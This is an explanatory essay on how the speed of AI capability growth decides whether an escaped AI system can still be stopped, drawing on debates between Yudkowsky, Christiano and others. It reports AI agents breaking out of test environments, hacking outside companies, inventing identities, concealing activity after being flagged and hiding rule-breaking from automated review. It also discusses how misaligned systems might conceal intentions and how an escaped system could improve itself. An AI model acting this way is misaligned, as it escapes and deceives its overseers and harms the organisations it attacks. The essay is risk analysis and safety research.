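# How takeoff speed determines whether an escaped AI system's failure is recoverable or catastrophic

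## What do takeoff speed, escape and recovery mean?

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching skilled humans at AI research to far exceeding them. Takeoff speed is how fast their capability grows during that period. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer may find it and shut it down, or the system may become too capable for anyone to stop. Writers on AI risk have long argued that the outcome depends on how fast AI capability is growing when the escape happens, including any growth the system itself drives by doing AI research.

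Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, traces the underlying worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that founders of computing including Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener also raised it, and that experts now disagree widely. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious damage. The subject became less theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ITWeb, *AI breaks through to the other side*, 2026).

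### Measures of takeoff speed

Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the real-world time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. According to the essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, he thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate. The research group AI Impacts lists his three categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom's measure is hard to apply because researchers do not agree on what would count as human-level AI or as superintelligence, so two people can watch the same events and date the start of takeoff years apart.

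*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff by economic growth, and calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. It is slow only in that the world passes through a stage of very rapid growth before it reaches an extreme one. Christiano expected that order because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and it will already change the world a good deal.

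The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff speed as the number of months between two milestones: an AI that can take over all the coding at an AI company, and superintelligence. Both milestones occur within AI development, where an escape would most likely begin, but someone still has to judge when a system has reached each one.

Tom Davidson's model measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom's. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People often call this a slow takeoff, but on Bostrom's scale it is no slower than moderate. Bostrom starts measuring only around human level, by which time most of Davidson's period would be over.

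The word "slow" causes some of the confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes how many people use it to mean smooth, or without sudden jumps, and suggests that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a jumpy one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the position that AI arrives but world economic growth never climbs to a very high rate, such as 30 per cent a year.

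Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months while physical technology hardly advances, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs machines that build chips and power plants as well as software that writes software, and the whole transition still takes only a few years.

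Her fast scenario shows a problem with any economic measure. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves around human level) from impact takeoff speed (how quickly its effect on the world grows). If capabilities advance faster than impact, an escaped system could become impossible to stop while world output statistics still look ordinary. Capabilities takeoff speed is therefore the one that matters for escape, and it is most useful to state it as a number of months or a doubling time.

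### Level, rate and lead

Arguments about takeoff often confuse an AI system's level of capability with the rate at which capability is growing, or with the lead that one system has over another. As a hypothetical example, suppose the best AI system has a capability level of 16 hours, meaning it can complete tasks that take a skilled person that long. Suppose also that the rate of growth is one doubling every four months in the length of task the best systems can complete. If this system escapes, and the best AI available to the people trying to stop it can complete only 8-hour tasks, the escaped system's lead is a factor of two, or four months.

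How large an advantage a lead of a few months gives depends on the rate of growth. With a doubling time of four months, a system that is six months ahead is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. With a doubling time of twelve months, it is ahead by a factor of only 1.4. Cotra describes an extreme case for countries. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country probably has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. The same reasoning applies to an escaped AI system, but if the system is a copy of a model that its developer can still run, it starts with no lead over the developer.

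Bostrom also proposed a formula for the rate, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Doubling the effort at the same recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement. Neither quantity measures how capable the system is now, so a single striking feat is weak evidence about takeoff speed. The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that the models were capable enough to find and use a previously unknown software flaw. Estimating how fast they were improving would require comparable measurements from different dates.

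### Misalignment and the kinds of escape

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

An escape is any case of an AI system running or acting beyond the limits its developer set, whether on the developer's own computers or elsewhere. Escapes vary widely in severity. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He says the first two have happened and the last two are hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

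An AI system breaks out when it leaves a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, as the OpenAI models did before attacking Hugging Face. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, which an AI system can do without having broken out. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic models that got into the infrastructure of three organisations after Irregular, an outside company testing them, gave them internet access by mistake. Of the incidents known by early August 2026, Transformer classes only the Hugging Face attack as a break-out. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the agents had internet access by design, and one of them invented several identities to persuade a volunteer on a software project to accept malicious code.

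A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. The term comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve one. The deployment is internal if the agents run on the developer's computers. For example, an AI research assistant might start fifty extra copies of itself on the company's machines, label them as a routine job, and set them to work on something nobody asked for. This is close to what Sourbut calls insider infiltration, and it remains hypothetical.

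Self-exfiltration, the nearest match to his full escape, is when an AI system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers its developer does not control, such as a server it has rented under a false name. If the copy then runs there, it is an external rogue deployment. This too is hypothetical outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model was led to believe that certain code and weights were its own, and copied them to new servers. They also report that models could not reliably get past steps such as the identity checks of cloud-computing companies, but the tests they cite used models from 2024 and 2025, so it would be unwise to rely on that result now.

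None of these categories depends on motive. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) objects to the language of "going rogue" because the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He has a point about that case, and motive does affect how hard an escaped system would resist capture. But an agent that exceeds its limits to complete an assigned task has still exceeded them, and somebody still has to find it and switch it off.

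### Recoverable and catastrophic failures

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition is more useful here because it also covers cases in which people can regain control, but only with extreme difficulty. Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on the division between these cases and those in which recovery is impossible. Governments need a plan for carrying out a recovery when one is possible. Otherwise, only what people do beforehand can help, such as fitting power supplies with physical shut-offs that humans control.

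The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is not necessarily a catastrophe. A program could copy itself from machine to machine for years, as some computer worms do, without doing much harm. Gruetzemacher agrees that outcomes would vary in severity, although he expects most of them to be bad and all of them to be permanent. A recoverable failure can also be severe. The most drastic countermeasures in his scheme include shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects that decision-makers accept in order to prevent something worse.

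A failure is recoverable if defenders can stop the system in time, whatever they must sacrifice to do so. It is catastrophic if they cannot and the system also has the capability and propensity to do harm on the scale Bengio and colleagues describe, up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

Regulators have set a lower bar for "loss of control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" but not to how hard that ability would be to regain. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and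 report.

By the standard of Bengio and colleagues, the incidents of summer 2026 were not losses of control. In the Hugging Face case, ITWeb reports that OpenAI noticed the unusual activity and Hugging Face's security team contained the attack before it caused broader harm. But the incidents did change the evidence on capability. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems showed behaviour that undermines control only in rudimentary forms and in laboratories. By August, Transformer reports, an agent in the British tests had edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone flagged its code as malware.

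### Response time and response window

Gruetzemacher divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. Response has two parts. Containment cuts the system off from the computers, networks and power on which it depends, and threat neutralisation removes whatever is left of it. For an escape, the time that defenders need is

response time = time to detect + time to verify + time to stop

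Stopping an escaped system has to include neutralising it, because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices. If defenders restore the network before finding those copies, they will have to contain the system again.

The response window is the time after the escape during which defenders can still stop the system. It closes when, for example, the system has more copies in more places than anyone can trace, or has become more capable than anything the defenders can use against it. The window and the defenders' response time are both measured from the escape, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose an escape goes undetected for ten days, and defenders then need two days to verify it and three to stop the system. Their response time is fifteen days. A sixty-day window would give them more than enough time, but a twelve-day window would close on the day they finished verifying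 the escape, three days before they could stop the system.

Detection is likely to take up much of the total time. In the incidents that Transformer reviewed, developers and testers took at least several days to notice the unwanted behaviour, and sometimes weeks or months. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than humans can make decisions.

The comparison does not fit every danger called loss of control. Barrett and colleagues contrast a decisive loss, an open and quick takeover, with an accumulative one, in which threats and weaknesses build up over years. A society that drifts into dependence on AI has no moment of escape from which to measure a response window. When a system does escape, takeoff speed matters mainly because it affects how long that window stays open. The question is then whether, at a given rate of growth, defenders can detect, verify and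 stop the system before the window closes.

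## Why would the speed of growth decide whether an escape can be undone?

An escape becomes permanent if defenders do not stop the system before the response window closes. Fast growth in AI capability could cause that in three ways, which writers often treat as one. First, the escaped system, or a more capable successor that it helps to build, may keep improving while defenders are still looking for it. Second, if the system is some months ahead of the defenders' own AI, faster progress makes that lead a larger gap in capability. Third, developers will have had less time to learn from smaller failures before the escape. Given some assumptions, the first two effects can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Most of the dispute is about the third, and a good part of that dispute has little to do with speed.

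### Growth during the response

A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver touches the brakes, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* applies the comparison to AI in general: people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and events could outpace them. For an escaped system, the distance covered before braking corresponds to how much more capable the system becomes during the response time. If capability doubles every d days, then over t days it grows by a factor of

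2^(t/d)

If defenders take eight days to respond, a system whose capability doubles every 120 days, the four-month rate in the earlier example, will be about 1.05 times as capable as it was when it escaped. With a doubling time of 30 days the factor is 1.2, and with 10 days it is 1.7. A plan that would have stopped the system on the day it escaped will probably still stop one that is 5 or 20 per cent more capable. Growth during the response therefore poses little danger to defenders who respond within about a week, unless capability doubles every couple of weeks or faster.

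Slow detection changes this. If two months pass between the escape and the shutdown, the three factors become 1.4, 4 and 64.

AI Impacts also lists an important counterargument, that AI will probably help people detect and respond to dangers faster, as well as speeding up the dangers themselves. In the formula, only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters. If the doubling time fell from 120 days to 10, defenders could hold growth to a factor of 1.05 by cutting their response time from eight days to sixteen hours. AI monitors that read logs around the clock might find an escape that quickly. It seems less likely that a cloud company would agree within hours to disconnect a paying customer, or that a foreign government would order it to within that time.

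### A lead in months as a gap in capability

Suppose the escaped system is 90 days ahead of the best AI defenders can use. The same formula gives the size of the gap, with the lead in place of the response time.

| Doubling time | Growth over an 8-day response | Gap from a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.05 times | 1.7 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 8 times |
| 10 days | 1.7 times | 512 times |

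Suppose we measure capability by the length of task a system can complete, and the defenders' AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. At the slowest of these rates, the escaped system can complete 27-hour tasks. At the middle rate it can complete 128-hour tasks (about three working weeks), and at the fastest, tasks of about 8,200 hours (four years of one person's work).

The lead matters more than the delay here because 90 days is longer than eight, and exponential growth magnifies the difference. If defenders took six months to respond to a system with a one-week lead, the delay would matter more. Defenders can work to shorten their response time, but they can do much less about a lead once the system has escaped, because if both sides' AI improves at the same rate, the defenders stay 90 days behind however quickly they act.

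The effect on the response window is easiest to see with an invented margin. Say that defenders can stop any system up to four times as capable as their own best AI, since they also control the power supply, the networks and the police. Say too that their AI does not improve during the response, while the escaped system does. Then

response window = d × log₂(margin) − lead

Fourfold growth takes two doublings, so a system with no lead leaves a window of 240, 60 or 20 days at doubling times of 120, 30 and 10 days, and an eight-day response succeeds in all three cases. With a 90-day lead, the window is still 150 days at the slowest rate, but it falls to minus 30 days at the middle rate and minus 70 at the fastest. A negative window means the system was already beyond the defenders' reach when it escaped, so no response would have been quick enough. With a 90-day lead, the window reaches zero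 at a doubling time of 45 days. A different margin would change that threshold, and nobody knows the real margin.

An escaped system could have a lead of some months over defenders without improving at all. Its developer still holds the original model, which is just as capable as the copy at first, but might not dare to use it. If the copy escaped because the model is misaligned, the original probably shares the fault, and the best AI that the developer still trusts may be older and weaker. Other defenders, such as the security team of a company that the system has broken into, may have access only to models already on sale.

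### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that a system's power to resist shutdown grows in step with whatever doubles every d days. But a system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard to switch off. It still needs chips and electricity, which may hold it back. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out Davidson's model, uses a growth model in which unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. If power to resist shutdown has a similar ceiling, a 512-fold gap in task length might mean a much smaller gap in that power.

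The error could also run the other way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argued this in a discussion with Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An AI system that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has reason to wait, because it will be caught if it tries anything, but a system that can hide all of it has reason to act. The technical difference between them may be slight, and Yudkowsky suggests that the weaker one might precede the stronger by only two hours. If a system's power to resist depends on thresholds like this, a modest growth factor could take it from harmless to unstoppable.

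The other large assumption is that the escaped system also keeps improving. Which side fast growth favours depends on whether it can. If it runs on stolen or rented computers with the same weights it left with, while the developer goes on training new models, only the defenders' AI improves. If the escaped system starts 90 days ahead of the defenders' trusted models, they catch up after 90 days at any doubling time. From then on, faster growth works against the escaped system. With a 10-day doubling time and no lead at the start, the defenders' AI would be 1.7 times as capable as the escaped system after eight days, which is the same factor as in the table with the advantage reversed.

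### Could one system get far ahead?

A 90-day lead at a 10-day doubling time is close to what the economist Robin Hanson thought implausible when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson doubted that one project could start small and improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world before anyone could copy it. In his view, a capable system consists of many separately useful parts and pieces of knowledge. Most progress comes from accumulating these across the whole economy, and innovations spread because they leak or their owners sell them. If he is right, an escaped system that had to hide would lose access to the source of most improvements, while the firms and governments trying to stop it would still have access.

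In Yudkowsky's hostile summary, Hanson expected skill to be specific to each domain, and somebody else always to have a precursor 90 per cent as good. Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted this. AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, contained little that was new by the field's standards but still broke the trend in computer Go performance. The language model GPT-3 could do many different kinds of task. The generality of language models counts heavily against the idea that each skill needs its own machinery. It is weaker evidence against leakage, the part of Hanson's case that bears most on an escape, because a rival can copy a general method as well as a narrow one.

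According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, but still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He attributes AlphaGo's jump in performance to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the records, and he thinks even that jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. By the time AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, he expects so much money to have gone into every promising method that no large improvement will have been overlooked.

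Christiano argues that if some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then a system that existed years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. He expects AI to take over AI research gradually, with progress doubling in perhaps twelve months, then six, then three.

Yudkowsky answers that continuous causes can have abrupt effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was almost critical but produced nothing of note. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction dies out, shrinking to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. He also doubts that investment will be spread so evenly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small part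 of all spending on transport, and somebody might put a billion dollars into the decisive method before anyone else has put in a hundred million.

Christiano has some historical support. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists how long world output took to double each time and divides each doubling time by the next. The ratio was below two for all five doublings since 1913, and between two and three for the four from 1100 to 1913. It may have exceeded four around the beginning of agriculture. The report's best guess for the transition to advanced AI is a couple of ratios of three or four. It gives more than a 20 per cent chance of a ratio above eight, such as a twenty-year doubling followed by a two-year one.

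These figures are weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who expects world output to stay on trend until the day an AI system destroys the world. He says regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems, however capable, from showing up in the statistics. Even according to the report, economic measures lag behind capability. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet that would pay out before the end of the world, but had not found one by the end of the session. Christiano proposed a year of 10 per cent world growth, which he thought very likely to happen before then. Yudkowsky said such a year would sound more like Christiano's forecast than his own, but that his view did not rule it out.

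On Christiano's gradual path, an early escape would leave defenders a lot of room to respond, but a late one might leave none, even though growth never jumps. Doublings of twelve, six and three months take 21 months in all. If the halving continued, every later doubling would fit into another three months, though something, such as the supply of chips, would presumably prevent this. A 90-day lead amounts to a factor of 1.2 during the first doubling, 1.4 during the second and 2 during the third, then 4 and 16 at the next two steps. The gradual path does give people nearly two years to see where things are heading.

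### Learning from smaller failures

Whether those two years would help depends on what people could learn in them. A smaller failure reduces the danger of a later one only if several things happen in order. A system has to misbehave while it is still weak enough for people to stop. Someone has to notice and recognise the behaviour as an early form of something worse. Developers then need time to find and apply a fix, and the fix has to work on later, more capable systems.

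Faster growth most clearly makes recovery harder by leaving less time to find and apply a fix. In a 2021 passage quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if little time separates the first serious warnings from highly capable AI agents, people will have less chance to take those warnings into account in research and decisions. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds that the most useful safety research will probably use systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and that a faster takeoff leaves less time to work on those systems.

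Under the growth formula, if the best lessons come from systems at least half as capable as the first that could defeat humanity, researchers have one doubling time to learn them, which is 120, 30 or 10 days at the three rates. If only systems within 10 per cent of the dangerous level are similar enough, they have about 18 days, five days or a day and a half. Training and testing a new model takes longer than that, so at the faster rates the first dangerous system would arrive before researchers had finished studying the last safe one.

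Speed also affects how long the warnings last. The systems most likely to give a useful warning are capable enough to try something but not capable enough to know that they will be caught. Less capable systems do nothing worth noticing, and more capable ones may hide their misalignment if they are misaligned. If this range spans two doublings, systems pass through it in eight months at the slowest rate in the table and in less than three weeks at the fastest. The systems in the 2026 incidents were apparently within the range, since people found out what they had done.

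### The argument from one critical try

Yudkowsky thinks the main problem is the last condition, that a fix has to work on more capable systems. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call the periods on either side of that point Before and After. A comment defending the book under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that people can observe their failures and learn from them before, but a failure after kills the observer. Even if the transition is smooth, what people learned before still has to hold after.

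In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) ties the critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. In one of his four versions, a single AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other. Applied to escape, the argument is that defenders can undo every escape up to a certain level of capability and none above it, so all their experience will come from escapes they could undo.

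The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Observer, an American spacecraft that cost $813 million. Contact ended after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to the best reconstruction, a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. The fault appeared only after the stress of launch and eleven months in a vacuum, when nobody could reach the spacecraft to repair it. The mission was approved nearly eight years before launch, so a shortage of time does not seem to have been the main problem. The AI case is worse in one respect, because the engineers who lost the Mars Observer were still there to investigate.

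Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. A system loses its incentive to behave well once it is sure of winning, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. He expects a system that has just begun to understand what its operators dislike to avoid some of those things, which will please the operators rather than alarm them. Even an alarming event may not bring a proportionate response. He says that if a smaller attack with a plane preceded those of September 11, 2001, the world's response to it was evidently on a different scale. He also thinks the handling of Covid shows how little a visible emergency changes the way institutions work.

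The examples from 2001 and Covid concern how people respond, and more time might improve that response. But if a misaligned system has an incentive to behave well because it would otherwise lose, studying it for ten months instead of one yields more observations of the same good behaviour.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano, quoted in a comment under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, objects that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano agrees with the first, that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the second, that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and expects researchers to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error.

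His reasons depend on his expectation of continuous growth. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, then earlier systems could do nearly as well at whatever the dangerous one does, and some of them will have tried it and visibly failed. Defenders will also have AI that is almost as capable. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* says that under continuous growth, each new system is only slightly better than the systems monitoring it.

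The weak point, raised in a reply on the same page, is that a system that cannot yet win has no reason to defect. It can pass as one of the trusted older systems and try to influence how people build the next ones. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, most of the monitors will eventually be misaligned too, so having nearly equal AI will not help the defenders. According to the same reply, a continuous takeoff still gives more warning, because some systems, especially weaker ones, will presumably defect too early.

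In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano predicts that AI systems will do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and that the central question will be whether the monitors fail together with the systems they monitor. He also explains how a fix can backfire. Suppose an AI system misbehaves and disables a server, and its developer responds by training it with a penalty for what it did. The system may learn not to do such things, or it may learn to make sure that no human ever finds out and applies the penalty. Both lessons would have avoided the penalty, and Christiano says it is very unclear which one training would produce.

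This makes warnings hard to rely on, because visible failures should become rarer after repeated corrections whether the corrections worked or the systems learned to hide them. Researchers would need another way to tell the two apart, such as giving a system what looks to it like a safe opportunity to misbehave. Christiano still thinks that if these dangers are real, there will probably be clear experimental evidence of them in advance.

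There is now some evidence on whether fixes carry over. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), a team at Anthropic set AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best method for deception still worked when the team applied it to a model 4.5 times larger, and it held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations. The team cautions that the result covers only the ten failures it chose and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole. The team also checked 1,601 of the agents' research runs and found cheating in 2.4 per cent of them. In some of these, the agent hid a step that broke the rules so that its method would pass an automated review.

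The result gives Christiano some support. A correction that worked on the smaller model also worked on the more powerful one, and monitoring exposed the agents that cheated. But neither model had a real opportunity to defeat its developers, so the experiment could not test the change in incentives that worries Yudkowsky. He could also point out that the audit may have missed some cheating. No experiment on systems too weak to win can fully answer him, so his position is hard to refute, and the lack of a refutation is little evidence for it. Engineers routinely apply results to new conditions, often successfully. To show that this will fail here, Yudkowsky needs to identify what changes at the critical point and why earlier tests would miss it. His argument about concealment is the best candidate.

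### What slower growth can and cannot buy

If lessons from this year's systems carry over to next year's, speed matters a great deal, because developers mainly need to find and apply a fix before the next doubling. A 120-day doubling time gives them twelve times as long as a 10-day one. If lessons do not carry over, the extra time helps far less. Yudkowsky makes this point, and thinks everybody still dies even in a world close to the one Christiano describes, where AI advances through many small innovations and everyone can see the direction of progress.

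That claim is too strong about speed, even if he is right about incentives. A misaligned system that intends to wait until it can win has to stay hidden until then, and slower growth makes the wait longer. If it first forms the intention at half the capability it needs, it has to hide for one doubling time. If each day of hiding carries a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the total chance is about 70 per cent for a doubling time of 120 days, 26 per cent for 30 days, and about 10 per cent for 10 days. These figures assume that the system still makes mistakes. If its concealment is already perfect, the daily chance is zero and the length of the wait makes no difference.

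## Can an escaped system improve itself, and does it matter where it runs?

An escaped system becomes more capable while people respond to the escape only if it can keep improving itself, which takes computers, data and time to run experiments. It would have few computers if it ran on servers rented under a false name, and a great many if it stayed inside the company that built it.

### Ways for a system to improve itself

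The easiest way for an escaped system to improve itself is to leave the model unchanged and improve the software around it, which developers call scaffolding. The system could write itself better instructions, keep notes between sessions, build tools for common jobs, or have ten copies attempt a task and keep the best answer. None of this involves training, so the system needs only the computers it already runs on and some practice tasks whose results it can check. It can test new instructions in minutes. It does not need its own weights, because it could run the scaffolding on a rented server and reach the model through the developer's paid service.

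Some skills are hard to improve this way. A system can practise programming, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but it cannot practise hiding from a particular security team without risking discovery. The base model also limits what better scaffolding can achieve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) suggests that returns to scaffolding improvements may diminish steeply while the base model stays the same.

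Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of good work or rewarding it for completing tasks. The system must hold its own weights, and training a model in full takes several times as much memory as running it. The system also needs examples better than its usual output, or tasks that a program can score. A run may take hours or weeks, and finding a method that works takes many runs. Anthropic's automated researchers, which looked for training methods that reduce misbehaviour, made at least 1,601 research runs. The gains can be large. Davidson and Houlden give the example of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI developed with such techniques.

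Of the ways an escaped system could improve itself, training a successor from scratch takes the most computation. Davidson and Houlden assume, as a rough calculation, that training an AI able to do all of an AI company's research would take 10^28 arithmetic operations. A cluster (a large group of linked computers) that performs 10^21 operations a second would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. The system would also have to assemble the training data and first run many smaller experiments to decide what to train.

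People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for several of these processes. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says that differing definitions have caused a lot of confusion. Here, the phrase means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A system that only rewrites its own instructions is improving itself, but it will probably reach the limits of its model before long, because sustained growth needs new models.

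### The feedback loop

If AI does the research, better AI means more research, which leads to better AI. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

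Eth and Davidson (2025), whose work Davidson and Houlden extend, used a model from growth economics to compare the two effects. The model holds the number of chips fixed and follows the level of AI software, S. Software doubles when it improves by as much as if the developer could run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. In the simplest version,

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

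Here λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The other parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software cuts the progress from a given amount of effort by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Since AI supplies the effort, each doubling of software also doubles the effort. Together, these effects make each doubling take 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

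Suppose the first doubling takes four months and λ is 1. The table compares two values of β. When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and when β is 1.25, about 1.19 times as long.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 2.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1 month | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5 days | 19 months |
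| All ten doublings | 13.2 months | 8.2 years |

With r at 2, even an endless series of doublings takes only 4/(1 − 0.707), or about 13.7 months. At that point the formula gives infinitely good software, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They put the ceiling between six and sixteen factors of ten above the first AI that can do all the research. They base part of that range on a comparison with human learning, which takes roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime, ten thousand times fewer than the training run in their example.

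Training time also limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the pace of progress doubles, training runs have to take half as long to keep up, and developers would have to use some of their software gains to shorten them. With r at 2, the pace doubles after every two doublings of software. If shortening the training runs takes one more doubling, the pace doubles only after every three, and the formula diverges after 19.4 months. Davidson and Houlden included this effect in their own simulations and found that it hardly changed the results.

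The two cases in the table differ enormously after a year, but in the first two months software improves by roughly 40 per cent in both. If defenders stop an escaped system within that time, it makes little difference whether r is above or below 1. They would instead need to know how fast the system was improving when it escaped. The value of r matters more if an escape goes undetected for many months, and it also affects how fast AI is already improving when a later escape happens.

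### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden start from data on image-recognition software collected by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They adjust this figure in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because a developer can use more efficient training to build a more capable model as well as a cheaper one.
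- They raise it to 4 to include fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar improvements.
- They lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments, which has been growing, would stay fixed in their scenario.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers have been making easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and with a fixed supply of chips there would be no new scale.
- They lower it to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen as software approaches its limits.

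Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates. The median depends heavily on the individual steps. The same calculation ends below 1 without the doubling in the first step, and at about 2 without the step for fixed hardware.

An r of 1.2 would produce only mild acceleration. With the other parameters at Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling initially takes about 97 per cent as long as the last. Most of the speed in their forecast comes when AI first takes over all the research. They imagine a company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also estimate that software has recently been doubling every three months, so the median speed-up would cut the doubling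 time to about 11 days. In their median case, the feedback loop then shortens it only to about ten days before diminishing returns begin to lengthen it again.

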